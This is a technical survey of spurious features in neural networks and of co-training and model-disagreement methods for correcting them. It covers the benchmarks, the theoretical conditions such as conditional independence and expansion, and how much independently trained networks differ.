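# Co-training and Disagreement Between Models as Remedies for Spurious Features in Neural Networks

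## Spurious features and what a second model can add

A neural network trained to classify labelled images can use anything in an image that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the task. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the labelled data but not in the data the model is meant for. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then it does badly on patients who have not yet been treated.

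Some researchers try to correct errors caused by spurious features by adding a second model. Two networks that rely on different features will disagree on some images, often those where a spurious feature no longer predicts the label. These disagreements can be found without labelled images.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Photographs of cows are the usual illustration of spurious features. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran such photographs through a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. They also tested a classifier on wildlife photographs from fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19% of images wrong at the locations it was trained on and 41% wrong at new ones. Cropping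 each image to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double.

Lee and colleagues use a cleaner version of the example, in which every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. A model could classify by the animal or by the background, and both rules would fit every label.

| Image | Answer by animal | Answer by background | In the labelled data? |
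|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | yes |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | yes |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | no |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | no |

The two rules give different answers only on photographs of cows on sand or camels on grass, and the labelled data contain neither. Holding back some of the labelled photographs as a test does not help, because they have the same gap and both rules score 100% on them.

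A test set can hide the failure even if it includes a few exceptions. When 95 of 100 test images show the expected background, the background rule scores 95%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) therefore also reports worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group of test images, with one group for each combination of class and spurious feature. The example has four groups, and the background rule's worst-group accuracy is zero.

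### Why ordinary training settles on the shortcut

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained sets of models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Models with matching test scores behaved very differently on unusual inputs.

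D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict in the data. Their example of a conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on those data has to use them. The cow and camel example has no such conflict, because a rule based on the animal loses no accuracy on the labelled data. A method that looks for a second rule can therefore succeed only if a second rule fits the labels about as well as the first, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method.

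Underspecification alone would leave the choice between animal and background open. In practice, training favors one over the other because every training procedure has an inductive bias, a tendency of the architecture, input processing or training method to favor some of the solutions that fit the data. Simplicity bias is the preference for simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines simplicity precisely for synthetic data, where a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. The paper then tests which features a network uses by shuffling one feature at a time across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. A fall to chance accuracy shows that the network depended on that feature, while unchanged accuracy shows that the network ignored it.

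Given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient on its own to predict every label, the networks used only the simple one. They relied on this shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. When the simple feature could reach only 95% accuracy and the complex features could reach 100%, the networks stopped at about 95%, and a search over training settings did not change this.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace much of the simplicity bias to network architecture, particularly the ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They used an algorithm to design new activation functions for each task. On ordinary image classification, the new functions brought almost no gain over ReLUs, so the bias suits that task well. On datasets with shortcuts, different functions steered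 networks towards different image features. Designers can therefore alter the simplicity bias, though removing it everywhere would do more harm than good.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) gives a proof that shows how the preference for shortcuts arises during training. It analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all plus or minus one. The true label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR), a rule that no single straight boundary can express. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

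Early in training, the weights on both features grow geometrically, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of about √*d*. The network soon classifies by the shortcut alone. The shortcut holds on nearly all the examples, and by then the network classifies these correctly by a wide margin. They therefore contribute almost nothing to further updates, and the weights on the true feature almost stop growing. As *d* increases, accuracy tends to 1 where the shortcut holds and to 0 where it fails. This happens even with enough examples to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

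The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log *d*. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept λ at a large enough constant in simulations, the weights on the shortcut rose and then fell, and some neurons learned the true rule later in training. The shortcut remained in a separate set of neurons. Labelled exceptions therefore help the network learn the true rule, and the hardest case is complete correlation, in which the shortcut predicts every label correctly.

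In the still simpler model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the network learns the shortcut faster than the true feature exactly when β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>, where β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature, and 2α − 1 measures the imbalance of the data. If α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with a two-way label, 2α − 1 is 0 when the shortcut and label are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. At α = 0.95 it is 0.9, so the true feature must be at least nine-tenths as strong as the shortcut to be learned at least as fast.

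### Shortcuts in large vision-language models

These analyses concern small networks and artificial data, but spurious features also mislead models trained on billions of images, which may have seen many cows on beaches. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 spurious correlations from existing benchmarks. In a typical case, an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" even though the sun is visible. On the original images, the best model scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing.

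That comparison overstates the weakness, because the researchers started from questions that GPT-4o, one of the models, got wrong. They also generated ten new images for each correlation, on which the models scored between 23% and 51%, against 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. This test also involved some selection, since a correlation stayed in the set only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. The gap is still large across all 15 models. Further training on the generated images raised one model's accuracy from 35% to 78% on correlations it had not seen, but lowered its overall performance by about 14 points.

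Increasing model size alone does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models that classify an image by matching it to a short text description. The rank correlation between number of parameters and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general recognition benchmark. The correlation between number of parameters and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on a task with one shortcut and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object mislead. Three models within about two points of each other on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

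The data mattered more. At around two billion training images, models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered one averaged 54%. Better data therefore removes part of the problem, but someone who already has a skewed labelled set and many unlabelled images needs another method.

### Two uses of disagreement

Suppose one model classifies by the animal and another by the background, and both are applied to a large collection of unlabelled photographs. They agree on cows on grass and camels on sand, but disagree on cows on sand and camels on grass, the combinations missing from the labelled data. Comparing their predictions therefore finds these images without any labels, but it does not show which model is right, because the labelled data favours neither.

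The second model also has to use different features from the first, and training the same network again seldom achieves that. D'Amour and colleagues found that a new random seed can change which rule a network learns, but not where simplicity bias is strong. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature. Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on bird photographs in which the background predicted every label. The pair had a worst-group accuracy of 35%, and choosing the better of the two using a few extra labels gave 36%, as expected if both networks classified by background.

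Two families of methods seek useful disagreement between models but treat it in opposite ways. Co-training starts with models that already differ because each predicts from its own view, a part or representation of the input. One might see only outlines and the other only small patches of texture and colour. Each model labels the unlabelled images about which it is most confident, and both then train further on these pseudo-labels. When the outline model labels a cow on sand as a cow, the other model has to fit an example that the background rule gets wrong. Co-training uses disagreement to correct the models, and the disagreement shrinks as training proceeds. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) found in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* that, over successive rounds of co-training, a shape-based and a texture-based network became more alike in which test images they got right.

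Diversification trains several models, or several output heads on one shared network, to fit the labelled data while making different predictions on the unlabelled images. The models do not need to differ at the outset. Each resulting predictor is a hypothesis about what the labels mean, and a separate step then selects one. In the running example, the label of a single image of a cow on sand is enough to make this choice.

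Co-training and diversification differ in practice mainly in when someone must supply knowledge about the shortcut. Co-training requires it at the start, when the views are chosen, because at least one model must be fairly insensitive to the shortcut. Otherwise the models will train each other to use it and agree on the wrong rule. Diversification requires it only after the candidate models exist, when someone must choose between them.

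### The test sets

Most experiments on these methods use a handful of datasets in which researchers know the shortcut, or have put it there themselves.

| Test set | Label to predict | Spurious feature | Exceptions in the labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | few; 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images |
| CelebA hair colour | blond or dark hair | gender | few; 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images |
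| MNIST-CIFAR pairs | automobile or truck | handwritten 0 or 1 | none |
| Tinted STL-10 | ten kinds of object | colour tint | none |
| Camelyon17 | tumour or no tumour | not known in advance | not known |

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on photographs of scenery, and they took the hair-colour task from a collection of celebrity portraits. Networks trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group, and 94.8% on hair colour but 41.1% in the worst group. The networks had classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so they had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

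Jain and colleagues reverse the CelebA hair-colour task by training models to predict gender, with hair colour as the shortcut. Their labelled set has 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men, and their unlabelled set has 1,000 images of each of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. A classifier that used only hair colour would score 50.2% on their test set. They report ordinary accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, so their CelebA figures are not comparable with those for the original task.

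An MNIST-CIFAR image has a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. Shah and colleagues designed the dataset so that zeros always appear with automobiles and ones with trucks. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In their version, Lee and colleagues add unlabelled images in which the digits and photographs no longer follow this pairing, and treat the photograph as the true feature.

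To make tinted STL-10, Jain and colleagues chose a colour for each of ten object classes and tinted all 1,000 labelled images with the colour of their class. They left the unlabelled and test images untinted. A standard network trained on the labelled images scored 14.0% on the test set, where guessing would give about 10%.

The suffix "CC" marks versions with complete correlation. To make Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues removed every labelled example that contradicts the shortcut, so no labelled waterbird stands on land and no labelled man is blond. The unlabelled images still include examples that contradict the shortcut. Methods designed for rarer or weaker shortcuts sometimes did worse than random guessing on these versions.

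Camelyon17 is the only dataset in the table without a planted or pre-identified shortcut. It contains 455,954 labelled images for tumour detection and 600,030 unlabelled images from a hospital absent from the labelled data. Any difference between hospitals can mislead a model. The dataset has no group labels for these differences, so researchers report overall accuracy at an unseen hospital.

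## What two views must satisfy

Co-training was developed to reduce the need for labeled data, not to remedy shortcuts. Its theory gives conditions under which two models that label data for each other become more accurate. These conditions concern how the views relate to each other and to the true label, and theorists loosened them over about 20 years. Two views that contain the same shortcut violate even the looser conditions.

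### Web pages and the links to them

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced the method using web pages as the example. One view is the words on a page, and the other is the words in links to it from other pages. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty member's home page. A program can therefore label that page from the link alone, then use the page's text to learn which words, such as "research interests", are typical of faculty pages.

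Blum and Mitchell's theory rests on two assumptions. Sufficiency means that each view alone determines the label, so one rule using only the words on a page and another using only the words in links to it can each label every possible page correctly. Conditional independence means that once the true class is known, knowing one view doesn't help predict the other. For example, faculty pages with "my advisor" in a link to them would have to be exactly as likely as other faculty pages to contain "research interests". Blum and Mitchell found conditional independence somewhat plausible because different people write the page and the links, but they added that the strength of the theorem that follows from it is a reason to doubt it.

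Sufficiency alone makes unlabelled pages useful. The pages can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every possible page text, a dot for every possible link text, and a line for every page that occurs, joining its two texts. Two lines that meet at a dot must have the same label, because the view they share determines it. One labelled page therefore gives the label of every page in the same connected part of the graph. If the unlabelled pages reveal the whole graph and it has *k* connected parts, the number of labels needed for an error rate of ε is at most on the order of *k*/ε, however many different pages there are.

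Conditional independence gives a much stronger result. The theorem starts from a weak rule in one view, for instance that a page containing the word "handouts" is the home page of a course. The rule must apply to a reasonable share of pages, and course pages must be noticeably more common among those than among pages in general. The theorem also requires an algorithm that can learn to classify pages from the other view when the labels contain random errors. Co-training can then reach any desired accuracy using only unlabelled data.

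The proof uses the weak rule to label every unlabelled page and trains a classifier on the link words with those labels. Let *p* be the share of all pages that are course pages, *c* the share that contain "handouts", and *q* the share of those that are course pages. The rule misses a share α of the course pages and wrongly marks a share β of the others:

α = 1 − *qc*/*p*  and  β = (1 − *q*)*c*/(1 − *p*)

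These add up to 1 − *c*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is below 1 whenever *q* is greater than *p*. If 22% of pages are course pages, 10% contain "handouts" and half of those are course pages, the rule misses 77% of course pages and wrongly marks 6% of the others. These labels are poor, but under conditional independence, whether a course page contains "handouts" does not depend on the words in its links. The errors are therefore random with respect to the link words, and a learner can average them out with enough pages. Blum and Mitchell prove that this works as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

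The experiment used 1,051 web pages, 22% of them course home pages, from the computer science departments of four American universities. Each of five runs set aside 263 pages for testing and started with only 12 labeled pages, three course pages and nine others. The classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate clue. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier chose four pages from a random pool of about 75: the one it most confidently classified as a course page and the three it most confidently classified as something else. Both classifiers then trained on all the pages chosen so far.

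| Training data | Error from page words | Error from link words | Error from both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| 12 labelled pages, then co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

A classifier that never predicted a course page would have an error rate of 22%. Co-training halved the error of the classifier that used page words but barely changed the error of the one that used link words, perhaps because links contain too few words to identify every course page. The experiment covers only one task, but page words and link words are unlikely to be exactly independent in it, so co-training can evidently succeed when the theorem's assumptions hold only roughly.

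### Why agreement limits error

Conditional independence also makes it possible to estimate error without labels. Suppose that two models choose between two labels, and that on images of one true class their error rates are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their views are conditionally independent, so are their errors within the class, and the rate of disagreement is

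*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>) + *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) = *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>.

The right-hand side equals *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>). When *e*<sub>1</sub> is at most one half, the second term cannot be negative, so the disagreement is at least *e*<sub>1</sub>. By the same argument, it is at least *e*<sub>2</sub> when *e*<sub>2</sub> is at most one half. For example, error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give a disagreement of 0.26. The inequality still holds after averaging over the classes, so the disagreement on unlabelled images is an upper limit on either model's error.

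Without independence, two models with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 can disagree at any rate from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how much their errors overlap. When that rate is 0.1, it is only half the worse model's error rate.

The condition that neither error rate exceeds one half also matters. Two independent models that are wrong 90% of the time disagree on only 18% of images, because both have nearly learned the true rule with the labels swapped. Two models that always answer "cow" never disagree, but they misclassify every camel.

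Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned this reasoning into a bound that works with a finite sample, any number of labels and models that may abstain. For each label *i*, take the unlabelled examples for which model 2 predicts *i* and model 1 gives some answer. Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the share of these for which model 1 gives a different label. Let ε<sub>i</sub> be an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of such examples grows and is larger for more complex models. Then define

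γ<sub>i</sub> = (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*) − *d<sub>i</sub>* − 2ε<sub>i</sub>.

If γ<sub>i</sub> is positive for every label, then with high probability the error of model 1 on class *i*, counting only the examples for which it gives an answer, is at most

(*d<sub>i</sub>* + ε<sub>i</sub>)/γ<sub>i</sub>.

With 5% disagreement and a sampling allowance of 1%, the limit is 0.06/0.88, or 6.8%. The bound excludes models that always give the same answer, because it requires model 2 to predict each label on enough examples. It cannot exclude a rule with the labels swapped, so matching each class to its correct name still takes a few labelled examples.

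The bound holds for all pairs of models at once, so an algorithm can search for the pair that agrees most. It also supports labelling only the examples on which a model is confident. A model that abstains on hard examples may have a very low error on the rest, even if guessing on the hard ones would bring its overall error close to chance.

### Allowing some dependence

Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledged that conditional independence is at best approximately true. Two views of one photograph share the animal's breed, its posture and the lighting, and any of these can make the views correlated within a class. Abney (2002) proposed a looser condition, called weak dependence, in *Bootstrapping*. *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a parameter λ sets the strength of the condition. Within each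 class, a share λ of examples behaves as if the two views were independent and the remaining 1 − λ may have any correlation, so λ = 1 corresponds to full conditional independence.

The derivation above needs only a small change. The independent share alone contributes λ(*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>) to the total disagreement, so neither error rate can exceed the total disagreement divided by λ, again assuming both error rates are at most one half. With λ = 0.5, error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 produce a disagreement of at least 0.13.

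Diakonikolas and colleagues use a lemma that does not need this condition. If two models disagree on less than a share ε of examples, their joint predictions match one of four rules on all but a share of less than 4ε/λ: the true rule, the true rule with the labels swapped, or one of the two constant answers. When the models disagree on 1% of examples, this bound is 8% for λ = 0.5 but 40% for λ = 0.1. Weak dependence is much easier to satisfy than independence, but agreement guarantees little when λ is small.

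Blum and Mitchell's proof no longer holds when the two views are correlated on some of the examples. Among those examples, a weak rule's mistakes can all fall on the same kind of example in the other view, and a learner that tolerates random errors has no protection against them.

Finding two models that agree is also harder than checking that they do. A halfspace, a rule that separates two classes with one flat boundary, is easy to fit to correctly labelled data. Finding the two halfspaces that agree most on unlabelled data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. *Efficient Co-Training of Linear Separators under Weak Dependence* (2017) presents the first efficient algorithm for halfspaces under weak dependence. The algorithm needs only one labelled example, but the data must be centred on the origin and leave a gap around the boundary.

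Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the search by asking a person to label examples on which the two models disagree. At least one model is wrong about each example, so every label corrects a mistake. If the learning algorithm in each view makes at most *M* mistakes before it finds the true rule, the person labels at most 2*M* disagreements. The person also labels some examples when both models are close to a constant answer. The total number of labels is roughly *M* divided by the share of the rarer class, and it does not grow as the required accuracy rises. Deep networks have no useful limit of this kind on their mistakes, so for them the result supports this way of choosing examples to label but does not guarantee that it works.

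### How labels spread between views

Independence and weak dependence are such strong conditions that, in theory, one round of co-training is enough under either. Even if one model confidently recognises only a few cows, those cows vary nearly as much in the other view as the whole class does, so the other model can learn the whole class from them at once. In practice, co-training takes many rounds, and neither condition explains why.

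Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, proposed a condition that does. Take all the examples of one class, and let *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> be those that model 1 and model 2 confidently recognise. The class is ε-expanding if, for every possible choice of *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub>,

Pr(in exactly one of *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ ε · min[Pr(in both), Pr(in neither)].

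One model can pass a label to the other only on examples where exactly one of them is confident. Expansion requires a minimum share of such examples at every stage until the models recognise the whole class.

Suppose one model recognises cows by outline and another by coat. There are four outlines and four coats, and each outline occurs with only two of the coats. The eight combinations are equally common.

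| Outline | Coats that occur with it |
|---|---|
| Standing | black, brown |
| Grazing | brown, white |
| Lying | white, spotted |
| Head-on | spotted, black |

At first the outline model recognises only standing cows. In round 1 it labels them for the coat model, which learns black and brown coats. In round 2 the coat model labels grazing cows with brown coats and head-on cows with black coats, so the outline model learns those two outlines. They also occur with white and spotted coats, which the coat model learns in round 3. In round 4 the outline model learns to recognise lying cows.

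The class in this example is ε-expanding with ε = 2/3. The tightest case is when one model recognises standing and grazing outlines and the other recognises black and brown coats. Of the eight combinations, three are then recognised by both models, three by neither and two by exactly one. If every outline occurred with every coat, as under independence, two rounds would be enough. If standing and grazing cows were always black or brown and the others always white or spotted, labels would never pass from one half of the class to the other.

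Expansion allows much more dependence between the views than the earlier conditions do. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each view consists of *d* numbers, and the second view copies the first except for one number, which is redrawn at random. The class still expands, with ε on the order of 1/*d*. Their theorem guarantees any desired accuracy after a number of rounds that grows in proportion to 1/ε.

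In return, the theorem requires models that are never confident but wrong. Balcan and colleagues simulated what happens without this requirement, using graphs with 5,000 clusters per class in each view and three links from each cluster to the other view. They made 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the links join clusters of different classes. Correct labels spread quickly at first, and wrong labels followed the same pattern after a delay. Overall accuracy rose and then fell, so extra rounds can undo earlier gains. In their approximate analysis, with two equally common classes, accuracy peaks when the share of positive examples correctly covered and the share of negative examples wrongly covered add up to 1.

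### Different models without separate views

Many tasks have no natural division into two views. Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, showed that two learning algorithms can improve each other on identical inputs if they differ enough. Suppose a student model trains on *l* correct labels and *u* pseudo-labels from a teacher model with error rate *a*. The true rule contradicts about *ua* of those labels. A wrong rule with error rate *b* that disagrees with the teacher at rate *d* contradicts about *lb* + *ud*. Training selects the rule that contradicts the fewest labels, so a wrong rule loses if it differs from the teacher more often than the teacher is wrong. If the student's error was at most *b*<sub>0</sub> before, the new limit is

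*b*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>0</sub> + (*u*/*l*)(*a* − *d*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *d* is the disagreement between the teacher and the retrained student. The limit falls only if *d* is greater than *a*. With as many pseudo-labels as true labels, a student limit of 0.2, a teacher error of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.15, it falls to 0.15.

Results on two of their datasets fit this pattern. On chess endgames with 100 labels, a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for a wide gap between classes) started with an error rate of 9.6% and naive Bayes with 18.6%. The two disagreed on 17.8% of positions, which is above the support vector machine's error rate but below that of naive Bayes. After 50 rounds, naive Bayes had improved to 13.6%, while the support vector machine was almost unchanged at 9.7%. On tic-tac-toe positions with 40 labels, the disagreement rate of 18% was far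 below the models' error rates of 36% and 39%, and neither model improved.

A third dataset, on mushrooms, fit the pattern less closely. With six labels, both models' error rates fell from about 17% to 13%, although the models disagreed on only 6% of examples. The theory allows for such gains while the pseudo-labels are few compared with the true labels, but does not guarantee further gains once the pseudo-labels dominate.

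*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) extended the analysis to many rounds. Its theorem guarantees an improvement in the first round if the initial disagreement is greater than both *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>/2 and *e*<sub>2</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub>/2. For error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, and independent models just exceed it with a disagreement of 0.26. If two independent models have equal error rates, their disagreement exceeds the threshold only if those rates are below 25%.

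These results favour a large disagreement at the start, whereas the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues favours a small one at the end. The two are compatible as long as the views are conditionally independent, because a student then cannot reproduce its teacher's particular mistakes. A student that sees the same input as its teacher can reproduce them. Wang and Zhou proved in 2007 that as pseudo-labels come to outnumber true labels, the student becomes a copy of the teacher, including its errors, so their agreement after many rounds is not evidence of accuracy.

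Wang and Zhou (2010) give the loosest condition in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*. They treat each view as a graph that links similar examples. If links join only examples of the same class, co-training labels every example correctly if and only if each unlabelled example has a path to a labelled one, using links from either view. If some links join different classes, the correct labels that reach an example must also outweigh the wrong ones.

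They used this condition to divide the page words from Blum and Mitchell's data into two artificial views. They tried ten random divisions and chose the one that connected the most unlabelled pages to labelled ones. The chosen division's combined graph had 9 separate parts, compared with 13 for a random division and 27 for the undivided text. Co-training with the chosen division worked better than using the undivided text, and almost always at least as well as using a random division.

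Wang and Zhou (2013) proved in *Co-Training with Insufficient Views* that co-training can improve accuracy even when neither view is sufficient to determine every label, as long as the views support confident predictions on different enough sets of examples. This matters for images because an outline or a patch of texture may not be enough to identify some animals.

### A shortcut in both views

Suppose each photograph shows a cow or a camel in the middle and is cut into left and right halves. Each half shows enough of the animal to identify it, so both views are sufficient, but each half also shows the background. If every cow in the labelled data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the networks trained on the two halves may both learn to classify by background.

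On a set of unlabelled photographs with equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, each network is wrong 50% of the time. The two networks never disagree, because both halves of a photograph always show the same background. If the views were independent, networks with these error rates would disagree on 50% of the photographs. Applying the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues as if the views were independent would therefore limit the error to almost zero, and adding more unlabelled photographs would tighten the bound further.

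The example violates each of the main conditions in turn.

| Condition | What it requires here | What occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 25% of cows have grass on the left and sand on the right | none |
| Weak dependence | at least λ × 25% of cows do | none |
| Expansion | at least ε × 50% of cows have grass in exactly one half | none |
| Disagreement above the teacher's error | the networks disagree on more than 50% of photographs | 0% |

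Co-training cannot correct two networks that rely on the same shortcut, because each supplies only labels that the other would have given anyway. Blum and Mitchell mention the extreme case, in which both views are identical and unlabelled data may give no useful information. Two views that differ in every pixel can fail in the same way if both reveal the shortcut.

### Unlabelled data from a different source

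A more basic obstacle to applying these theorems to shortcuts is that they assume labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, as Wang and Zhou state in their 2017 paper. Correcting a shortcut requires unlabelled data in which the shortcut fails more often than in the labelled data, so the two distributions have to differ.

When the labelled and unlabelled data differ in this way, good performance on labelled data no longer guarantees a useful starting model. A background classifier makes no errors on the labelled cows and camels but is wrong on half of the balanced unlabelled photographs. It is also likely to be confident in its mistakes, because it classifies a cow on sand as it would any other image with a sandy background. Choosing only confident pseudo-labels therefore does not remove the errors. These confident mistakes violate the expansion theorem's assumption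 that models are never confident but wrong.

A test of conditional independence on labelled data can make the two views look more independent than they are. When every labelled cow stands on grass, the background does not vary within the class, so the left and right backgrounds cannot be correlated within it. The dependence that matters appears only among unlabelled images, where researchers cannot test for it class by class because they do not know the classes.

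Some of the theory still applies if the views are conditionally independent in the unlabelled data, wherever the initial models came from. The bound of Dasgupta and colleagues is then valid, because it uses only unlabelled examples to measure agreement, and a few labelled ones are enough to name the classes. Agreement between two networks that both classify by the animal can therefore give a valid guarantee, but agreement between the two background networks cannot, since their views are not independent.

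Blum and Mitchell's theorem can apply even when the initial model relies entirely on the shortcut. Let the spurious ratio *r* be the share of unlabelled photographs in which the animal appears against the background it has in the labelled data. If there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and *r* is the same for both, a background classifier has an error rate of 1 − *r* on each class. The two rates add up to 2(1 − *r*), which is below 1 only if *r* is greater than 0.5. Suppose the second model's input contains the animal but not the background, and the animal's appearance is independent of the background within each class. At *r* = 0.7, 30% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but within each class the errors don't depend on how the animal looks, so the second model can still learn to tell cows from camels. At *r* = 0.5, the pseudo-labels contain no information about the animal. Below 0.5, most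 of them are wrong, so the second model would tend to learn the true rule with the labels swapped.

The most favourable starting point for co-training is one network that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background. On the balanced photographs, the animal network makes no errors, the background network is wrong half the time, and they disagree on half the images. By Wang and Zhou's 2007 condition, pseudo-labels from the animal network can help the background network, because the 50% disagreement exceeds the animal network's error of zero. The condition does not support using the background network's labels to train the animal network, because the disagreement does not exceed the background network's 50% error. Co-training sends labels in both directions, and the theorems do not determine which rule the networks will end up using when both rules fit the labelled data.

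## Building networks that rely on different features

Few photographs or texts come with a natural second view, the way web pages come with the links that point to them. Co-training on such data therefore requires either constructing two views or making two networks differ on the same input. To correct a shortcut, at least one of the networks must also be fairly insensitive to it.

### Measuring the difference

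Jain and colleagues compare two networks by running both on the same labelled test images and recording whether each classifies each image correctly. They then calculate the correlation between the two records. It is 1 if the networks are right on exactly the same images, and 0 if knowing whether one network is right on an image doesn't help predict whether the other is.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, use a more direct measure called error inconsistency, which is the share of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right. For accuracies *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> and correlation *r*, it equals

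*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 2*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> − 2*r*√(*a*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)*a*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>)).

On STL-10, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between two standard networks with accuracies of 54% and 55%. By this formula, exactly one of the two is right on about 22% of images. A shape network and a texture network with accuracies of 56% and 52% had a correlation of 0.21, so exactly one is right on about 39% of images. Someone who always knew which network to trust would be right on about 66% of images with the first pair and 74% with the second.

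Neither measure reliably detects a shared shortcut. A blurred photograph is hard for any network, so even networks that use different features have somewhat correlated errors. More importantly, only test images that contradict the shortcut can distinguish a network that classifies by animal from one that classifies by background.

### Why a new random seed is not enough

The easiest way to get a second network is to train the same one again from different random starting weights. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested how much this and other changes make networks differ, using 82 ImageNet models. They compared most of them with a standard ResNet-50 and chose models with similar accuracy (74% to 78%) so that differences in quality would not distort the result.

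Models that differed only in their starting weights had the least error inconsistency. Models trained with different settings, such as the learning rate, had more, followed by models with different architectures and then models with different training objectives. Models trained on different large datasets had the most. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5%, and ALIGN, a model trained on captioned images from the web, had 75.5%. Combining their predictions raised accuracy to 83.4%.

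When two networks were trained very differently, each also tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right. Networks that differed only in their starting weights did not show this pattern. The pattern matters for co-training because co-training uses confidence to choose pseudo-labels.

Simplicity bias helps explain why changing the random seed achieves so little. Shah and colleagues found that independently trained networks all rely on the simplest feature. Averaging several networks' predictions did help on one of their datasets, where several features were equally simple, but a shortcut is often simpler than the true feature.

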